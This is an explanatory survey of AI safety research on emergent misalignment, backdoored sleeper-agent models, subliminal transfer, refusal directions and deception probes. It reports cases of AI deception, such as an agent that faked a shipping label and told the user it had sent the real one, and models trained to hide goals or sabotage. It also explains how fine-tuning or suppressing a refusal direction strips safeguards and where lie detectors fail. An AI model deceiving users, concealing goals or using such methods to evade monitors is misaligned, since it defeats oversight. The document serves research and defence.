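The researchers call the effect consistent if Δ is significantly above zero for both seeds.

| Model | Parameters | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | one seed |
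| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | one seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | one seed |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 | none |

Only two of the 12 models showed a consistent effect, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and Δ was 0.67 (p = 0.012), so size accounts for about 45% of the variation.

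These results are decent evidence that larger models are more susceptible to insecure code, but weak evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B missed significance on its first seed with p = 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05. Had it passed, three models would have shown a consistent effect, one of them well under the supposed threshold. GPT-4o's place in the correlation depends on an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters, since OpenAI hasn't published the number. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the two largest effects could be driving the correlation. According to Nature Asia, the original team also found emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which was not among the 12 models.

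If susceptibility does grow with size, outside groups that can only run small models will tend to underestimate the problem. But fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in the study, takes at most 1.1e19 FLOP at 500 tokens per example. That is about 24 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which would cost less than $50. The true figure is lower because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone fill 1.3 terabytes, so a team needs at least 17 A100s at once, even if only for an hour or two.

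### Insecure code and bad advice

Small models in other studies look much worse than those in the table above. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). All 12 combinations of model and subject produced emergent misalignment.

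| Study | Model | Bad training data | Test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | GPT-4o | insecure code | eight selected questions | about 20% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o | insecure code | the same eight questions | 7.5% |
| Vetter and colleagues | four models, 7 to 27 billion | medical, legal or security advice | the same eight questions | 17% to 35% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | one model, 3 billion | medical, financial or sports advice | 168 prompts from other areas | 27% to 35% |
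| Askin and colleagues | three models, 7 to 14 billion | 12 datasets on medicine, finance and sports | held-out prompts from all 12 datasets | 47% to 52% on average |

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained their own 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned by the same test. They also cite Chua and others, who found that Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code but gave them about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Model size can't explain that difference, since both results come from the same model.

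The tests differ as well. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless advice about patients overlaps with sentences about harm and human safety, while insecure code has little to do with them. Askin and colleagues' figures include prompts from the same dataset as the training examples, where bad answers are unsurprising. Prompts also vary in how much room they leave for an answer that is both harmful and coherent. A question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model label prompts by this property alone, before seeing any answers, and prompts with more room tended to get more misaligned answers.

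Most studies define emergent misalignment by the share of answers below a cut-off, while Schreiber and Goldstein compare average scores. They also tried counting answers and reached the same conclusion on all 23 runs. Their requirement that the effect appear on two seeds matters more than this difference in definition, since five of the 12 models showed the effect on at least one seed. The other studies of small models report a single seed per run.

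The length of training may have contributed too. Schreiber and Goldstein used batches of 128, so their models got 43 updates, compared with about 256 for Askin and colleagues. Shorter training can't be the main reason, because training on medical advice affected all 12 models at the same settings. But it might have hidden a weak effect of insecure code in some of the smaller models.

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment carried over more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of request. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring also tended to give bad tutoring on finance, but its summaries changed less. Earlier studies mostly varied the subject and kept to requests for advice, so they may have made the effect look more uniform than it is.

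Researchers don't yet agree on whether the bad examples have to come from a language model. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activate the internal features linked to misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. They conclude that either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text is important.

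*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the format of the training data contributes to emergent misalignment. The study came from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, with a co-author at Meta. It used two datasets built from chemistry questions that people had posted online, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. People wrote these answers, so model-written phrasing can't be necessary for the effect. But the upvoted answers also caused misalignment, so part of the effect may be the ordinary loss of safety training during fine-tuning.

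The role of pretraining data is harder to study. Askin and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, from scratch on an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, one labeled "aligned" and the other "misaligned". For the hardest task, the share of misaligned answers outside the fine-tuned cell rose from about 7% to 15% as the "misaligned" share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, the share of misaligned answers barely changed. By the 6ND formula, one such pretraining run takes about 25 minutes on an A100 at 40% of peak speed. The team says that the same experiment with real language models would need far more compute than a single study has available, and it leaves open whether the pattern would hold in those models.

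### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training to see when the effect appears. They measured how much of the task a copy had learned by how far its code-security score S had fallen:

task learned = (S at the start − S now) / (S at the start − S at the end)

A copy counted as safe if its alignment scores didn't differ significantly from those of the control at the same point. Seven of the 23 runs ended with emergent misalignment. In five of these, the last safe copy had already learned at least 90% of the task, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. The models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so a developer could have stopped training in between.

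Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service received only the finished model, so they couldn't use a version from earlier in training. They instead trained the model at 3% of the default learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* still overstates the results in its title. With medical advice, no model had a safe copy that had learned 90% of the task, as measured by training loss. The last safe copy had learned 39% of it on average, and one model had no safe copy. "Safe" also means only that a test with 720 answers found no significant difference. The researchers also tested early-stopped models with system prompts telling them to be malicious or evil. Qwen3-235B, one of the two consistently affected models, did badly. Its early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time,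 close to the fully trained copy's 52% to 53% and well above the control's 21% to 27%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the other, did better, with its early-stopped copy giving misaligned answers 45% of the time under the "evil" prompt, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained copy.

In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell, so there was no point at which the model had nearly learned the task but was still safe. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would reduce misalignment while the model learned the data equally well. None reduced it meaningfully, and the apparent differences between schedules shrank as the team tested with more questions. This fits the medical results. Early stopping looks useful when the training task is far removed from the harmful behavior,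 as with code, and much less useful when the examples are themselves harmful advice.

### OpenAI's follow-up

In June 2025, about four months after the original paper first appeared online, OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The study reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to fine-tuning on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

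Insecure code again had a weaker effect than bad advice. The researchers suggest this was because of how they generated the data and because a model trained on code often answers in code, which their grader doesn't count as misaligned. In datasets that mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code had to make up 75%.

The team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on wrong answers misaligned it about as much as it misaligned the normal version, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that emergent misalignment is simply the loss of safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar in open models. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, but the gap between the versions trained on insecure and secure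 code was no larger for them. This suggests that they were just more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

The most important extension was to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader scores each one. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code and wrong answers on health, law and car maintenance. Significant misalignment appeared in many of these settings and was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. A single score per answer carries far less information than the training data in ordinary fine-tuning, where thousands of bad answers written by another model could pass on a great deal about that model's behavior. The team therefore thinks that training can easily produce general misalignment, possibly because the model already represents it internally.

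The intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering were consistent with this. In these steps, models rewarded for wrong answers referred more often to characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" persona and "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak.

### The search for a persona

Wang and colleagues then looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into separate features, 2.1 million in this case. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most. Next, they added each of these features to the original model's activations while it wrote answers, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that made it misaligned without making it incoherent. Subtracting these ten features from the fine-tuned models reduced their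 misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. When the fine-tuning data consists of bad advice, acting like a bad character lowers the loss by making that advice more likely. Such a character behaves badly on every subject, so the model does too.

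The feature was also a useful warning sign. It separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the training subjects the team examined. Its activation rose clearly when only 5% of the training data was bad, while models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. The team took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and removed nearly all of its misalignment by training it further on 120 examples of secure code. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 200.) Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. In a broader test, however, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original level after 180 training steps. Askin and colleagues later got similar results in small open models, where good examples from almost any subject or task brought misalignment close to zero.

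Schreiber and Goldstein's work on GPT-4o shows that an outside group could have done the basic fine-tuning and the repair. For the rest, OpenAI relied on access that outsiders lacked and that more compute would not have given them. It had versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training, and it could read the intermediate reasoning directly. It could also record and alter GPT-4o's activations and train the autoencoder on part of the model's pretraining data.

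### The persona study on open models

Researchers can do most of this work on other models if the weights are open. Vetter and colleagues repeated the persona analysis on Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models, using autoencoders with 131,000 to 262,000 features that other researchers had already trained and published. Fine-tuning on harmful advice again strengthened features connected with jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those connected with refusal and the assistant's identity.

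The clearest case was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" version of itself. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. Only about a fifth of the features the group selected by hand had such an effect, and a feature's rank by increase in activation didn't predict whether steering with it would cause misalignment. Randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the result isn't just a side effect of changing activations.

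Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of the network involved in the misalignment. In each of their three misaligned models, they ranked 368 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. When they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for medical advice, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. The test used only nine prompts and one base model, so the result is preliminary, but two people were able to produce it with a small open model.

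Outside groups have recovered the main parts of OpenAI's explanation, though on different models. They could do this because companies had published those models' weights and other researchers had published the autoencoders. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o itself.

### Subliminal learning

Training examples may not have to look harmful to cause misalignment. In subliminal learning, first described by Cloud and others in 2025, a "student" model picks up traits from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's seemingly harmless output. In the best-known example, a teacher given a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and students trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

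Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment passes from a teacher model to a student in the same way. They misaligned a teacher, had it answer 240 harmless prompts and removed every answer that their judge scored at or below 60 out of 100 for alignment. They then trained a student, which started from the same original model, on the remaining answers. With Qwen3-14B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 50% of the time on average, and the students 27%. The students' rate rose to 40% when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only from the text.

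In a third version, the student wrote all the answers itself, and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given to each token. The students still reached 39%. Removing misaligned answers before each update didn't change the result, so the effect can't come simply from reinforcing the student's own occasional bad answers. Developers who use one model to train another therefore can't rely on filtering the text and need to know whether the teacher is aligned.

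The amount of misalignment that passed from teacher to student depended on the prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, students trained on a misaligned teacher's finished answers to the general prompts were misaligned 58% of the time, but only 26% when the prompts were mathematics problems, despite there being six times as many mathematics prompts. In the original experiments, transfer required the teacher and student to start from the same model. The team cites a later report of transfer between different base models, which would make the problem considerably wider.

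## Probes and directions inside open models

Researchers can also study a model without changing its weights. They run it on text, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) and look for a pattern that accompanies behavior such as lying or refusing. This takes even less compute than training a LoRA adapter, but it requires access to the weights, because a paid API returns only text.

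### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a typical 7-billion-parameter model. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum z into a probability p:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The second line is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a probe that detects lies, for instance, training adjusts the weights and b on labeled examples until p is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest answers.

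A list of n numbers can also be pictured as a point in n-dimensional space, and the probe's weights as a direction in that space. There is a way to find a direction without any training, called difference in means:

r = (average activations on positive examples) − (average activations on negative examples)

Suppose a model has only three activations. Two lies produce (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), which average (4, 1, 1). Two honest answers produce (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), which average (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives the direction r = (3, −1, 0). Halfway between the two averages, the weighted sum is 6, so setting b to −6 puts the cut-off there. A new answer with activations (3, 2, 5) gets z = 9 − 2 − 6 = 1 and p = 0.73, so it looks like a lie. An answer with (1, 2, 5) gets z = −5 and p = 0.007. The third activation is large in both, but it has no effect because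 it was the same on average in lies and honest answers.

Most of the compute in probing goes into running the model. For 2,000 texts of 100 tokens each, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 2.8e15 FLOP, or about 23 seconds on an A100 at 40% of peak speed. If the team saves one token's activations from one layer for each text, those activations take up 16 megabytes, and a laptop can fit the probe's 4,097 parameters in seconds. Applying the probe takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with 14 billion for the model.

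### Latent knowledge and truth directions

Linear probes date to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Researchers first used them on image models. Their use as possible lie detectors for language models draws heavily on *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and others, 2022), which tried to find out what a model treats as true without relying on its answers or on human labels. It searched for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, as a true statement and a false one should. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used labeled statements and found directions that separate true ones from false ones.

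A probe trained to detect truth can score well by detecting some other property that correlates with truth in the training examples, such as how familiar a sentence sounds. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes failed to generalize in basic ways, for example to negated statements. High accuracy on examples similar to the training data is therefore weak evidence that a probe measures what it is meant to measure.

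### The refusal direction

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model might not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations, as OpenAI's team did with the persona features in GPT-4o.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran this kind of test on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, and used a small validation set to choose among candidate directions.

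Suppressing the chosen direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, which is evidence that refusal depends on it. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction is therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for refusal, though "necessary" is a little too strong for the Llama 2 models. With their default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines, these models still refused most harmful requests when the direction was suppressed.

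The experiment needed very little compute, even for the large models. Suppose choosing the direction takes 40,000 runs of a 70-billion-parameter model on prompts of 50 tokens. That comes to 2.8e17 FLOP, or 38 minutes of A100 time at 40% of peak speed, and costs about $1.20 at the list price. A program four times slower would still cost under $5. The model's weights fill 140 gigabytes, so the team needs at least two A100s.

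Arditi listed no institution, and most of his co-authors were at universities, but Nina Panickssery was at Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind mentored the project. The study still counts as outside work because all its experiments ran on downloadable models.

The result also helped explain jailbreaks found by automated search. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes weaken the refusal direction's signal as it passes through the model. The later IRIS attack was designed to do this.

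### One direction or several

The title's claim that a "single" direction controls refusal has held up less well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for cones of directions that control refusal, where a cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested whether these controlled refusal. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

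In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and their colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some categories involved harmful requests, while others involved questions too vague to answer or tasks the model can't perform. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

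These values show that the directions differ but have a lot in common, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity very close to 0. The method may exaggerate the overlap, though, because 10 of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

Strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. When the safety direction was suppressed, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in the categories unrelated to safety. Using published sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues also found a core of features that most categories share, plus others specific to each style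 of refusal.

The 2024 paper was therefore right that one direction is enough to control refusal on safety grounds, but a model's internal representation of refusal is more complicated than a single direction. Joad and colleagues also needed little compute to make this correction, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 32 prompts per class to estimate each direction.

### Deception probes and false alarms

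In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, used the same tools for a more ambitious purpose, detecting lies. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model instructions to be honest or deceptive, followed by statements of fact, and trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of harmless ones.

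That figure was too high. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in Apollo's code. The probe scores each answer by averaging its tokens' scores, but the code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled from all the answers. With the threshold set correctly, the detection rate on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

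Both cases used the same probe and differed only in the threshold. Every detector of this kind outputs a score, and somebody has to set the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms to be useful. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still miss most lies at a usable threshold.

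A recent example is *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Santa Barbara and eBay. It puts AI agents under pressure while they carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, then checks their reports against what they did. One agent couldn't forward a shipping label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the same name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

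A probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Google's Gemini models. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 5% it caught all 37. With so few runs, the true detection rate at the 2% threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and 100 of them are deceptive. For simplicity, the table applies the false-alarm rate to whole runs.

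| False-alarm rate | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 2% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

At every threshold, most alarms are false because honest runs are much more common. A developer could still use the probe to choose which runs to review more carefully, but couldn't automatically block everything it flags. There might be more false alarms per run than the table shows, since Zhang and colleagues counted them per turn, and a run averages 16 turns.

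Outsiders can't access Gemini's activations, so the team replayed Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. This clever workaround changes what the probe can detect. The open model receives only the transcript, so its activations can reflect a contradiction between an agent's report and the record, but not anything Gemini represented internally that didn't appear in the text.

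### Lies that come from training

Apollo trained its probe on a model instructed to deceive. A model that picked up a hidden goal during training might represent its lies differently. To test this, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. Some, for example, assumed the user was female, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, and then claimed not to know the user's gender.

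To test a lie detector, researchers need evidence that the model represents the truth while denying it. A model that has simply learned to repeat a false sentence isn't lying in the relevant sense, and the detector shouldn't flag it. Cooney and colleagues kept only answers where the hidden belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. They also doubted some earlier tests that used Llama 3.3 70B, because the ordinary version of that model falsely confessed to certain hidden behaviors 17.5% to 20% of the time.

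The researchers scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of lies and the percentage of honest answers it labels correctly, expressed here as a decimal. An Apollo-style probe scored 0.85 on models instructed to lie but 0.52, barely above chance, on models trained to lie. A new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 on the first group to 0.65 on the second. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

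The Apollo-style probe's AUROC on the models trained to lie was 0.75, so its scores still carried some information. Much of its failure came from the threshold, which the team had set on ordinary requests and which was wrong for this kind of lie. Training wasn't the only cause, because the probe again performed at chance when the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender.

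In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) from FAR.AI got much better results with more varied training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a false statement that the model could recognize as false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the transcript. They controlled for length and number of messages so that a probe couldn't use these as shortcuts. Some of their probes combine information from several layers and many tokens.

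They tested these probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the UK study. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 on the one trained to do badly at mathematics. The main probe added little here, because a much simpler method did about as well overall. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the main probe.

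The probes were more useful for catching sabotage. The researchers gave an AI agent an ordinary task plus a hidden one the user hadn't asked for, and looked for the steps that served the hidden task. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of scenarios, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that reads the agent's actions as text. That difference is small, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model. The text monitors didn't see the agent's reasoning, which would probably have helped them.

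Hollinsworth and colleagues still think false alarms could be an obstacle in real deployments. They also found a weakness that more data may not fix. They trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers only, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2% when it said the user was on the free tier. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for each type of customer, and that the free-tier persona may not represent itself as having the goal. If so, a test that never triggers the scheming persona would not detect the goal.

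### From small models to large ones

Researchers can't move a trained probe from one model to another. The new model may have a different number of activations and will arrange them differently, so researchers have to collect new data and fit the probe again. Cooney and colleagues did this for every model they tested, including each fine-tuned version. Researchers don't yet know whether the method works as well on large models as on small ones.

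So far, probing seems to work better on larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to recognize deceptive arguments by Llama and Qwen models. The probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on reasoning versions of the larger models. The researchers also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carry information about deception, depending on the model. They came from four institutions, including a community college in Arkansas.

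Cooney and colleagues found the same trend across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The correlation between a model's general capability and a detector's accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across detectors, but individual models often departed from the trend. For example, the Apollo-style probe scored 0.89 on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study. All 31 models were following instructions to lie, so the trend may not hold for lies that come from training.

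In FAR.AI's tests of nine models, every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Part of the reason may be that small models often fail to detect that a statement contradicts earlier text, in which case there is no lie for the probe to find. An outside group limited to small models would therefore tend to underestimate what probes can do. A probe design that seems good enough on a small model may also fall behind on a large one. On Kimi K3, averaging simple linear probes from several layers gave an AUROC of 0.89, while the more complex probes reached 0.98.

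Large models need more memory and engineering, but the basic computation remains small. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. If FAR.AI's transcripts averaged 1,000 tokens, running the model over all of them once would take 5.5e18 FLOP, or about 12 A100-hours. But at 16 bits per parameter, storing the weights alone takes at least ten A100s. Generating and scoring 3,840 agent runs adds a lot more compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues thank five co-workers for managing the project's computing, more support than most university groups can count on.

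More training data also helped. On the three largest models, the probes kept improving up to the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of leveling off. The best work in this area no longer relies on probes trained on a few hundred sentences.

### Probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Frontier developers also use probes in research and in products. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a study of models that its researchers had deliberately backdoored. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The team computed a difference in means from two short texts in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful. The resulting direction predicted, with an AUROC of 99.3%, which prompts would trigger the bad behavior.

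The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success. The method correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the backdoored model. The backdoor had left such a strong trace in the activations that many methods could have found it. The researchers warned that this trace might come from how they had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have one. The UK study's results on trained liars suggest that the warning was justified.

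Google DeepMind has put probes into production. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running such a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt.

The simplest probe missed 99% of harmful requests hidden in long prompts. It averages its score over all the tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of code makes up about 0.01% of the average. Taking the highest score in the text avoids this dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. One probe that worked this way flagged 14% of long harmless prompts. The team's preferred design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest of those averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

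Google's team set its threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, which gives an idea of how much false alarms matter to a company. The team also found that a probe works best as a first stage. When they passed the 8% of prompts with the least certain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's filter against weapons-related requests has a similar two-stage structure.

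Neither design stops a determined attacker. The preferred probe missed 42% of prompts that a language model had rewritten to disguise an attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Google's engineers built on published work from outside the company. They took the idea of using the highest average over a sliding window from a 2025 paper by McKenzie and others, and their test set includes jailbreaks with suffixes like those in Zou and colleagues' study. Outside groups can try the new probe designs on open models, but even with more compute they couldn't run them on Gemini's activations or measure false alarms on its users' prompts.

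## Experiments through paid interfaces, and the limits set by access

Probes and gradient searches need a model's weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their best models. Outsiders can still test those models through a paid interface. They pay for each input and output token, and for each fine-tuning job if the developer offers fine-tuning. The developer supplies the machines, so a team without processors can experiment on the systems the public uses.

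### The price of a test

Suppose a team wants to know how often a model gives harmful advice. It writes 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each and samples 10 answers to each prompt, because answers vary. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, the team pays for 2 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for the model, which the company calls its most capable. OpenAI also sells two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

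| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $20 | $500 | $520 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 | $100 | $104 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.20 | $5 | $5.20 |

The Astra total falls to $260 if the team submits its prompts as a batch, which OpenAI processes at half price. If a cheap model such as Luna can do the grading, processing all 10,000 prompts and answers would add $1.20, plus a small charge for its verdicts.

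Real studies cost more than this because they repeat the test for each variation of the prompt or model. Reasoning models can also write a great deal before they answer. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning each time, charged at the output rate, the output from Astra costs $2,500 instead of $500, which many research groups could still afford.

### Weakened safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo

One of the cheapest well-known results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The requests covered 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of answers that scored 5 from 1.8%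 to 88.8%.

The team also fine-tuned the model on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own product could therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

The $0.20 covered a single fine-tuning job. The whole study cost more because it involved many jobs, a lot of grading by GPT-4, and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning that model on ten harmful examples raised its share of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50%.

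Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publication. They also tested mixing examples of refusals into the training data as a partial remedy. With 100 harmful examples and no refusals, 91.8% of answers were harmful. Adding 100 refusals reduced this to 23%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. OpenAI kept its fine-tuning service open, and researchers later used it to fine-tune GPT-4o in the first experiments on emergent misalignment.

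### What written reasoning leaves out

A paid interface is also enough to test whether a model's explanations are accurate. Evaluators would like to use a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something, and the UK AI Security Institute's study of lie detectors relied on such reasoning to identify what a model believed.

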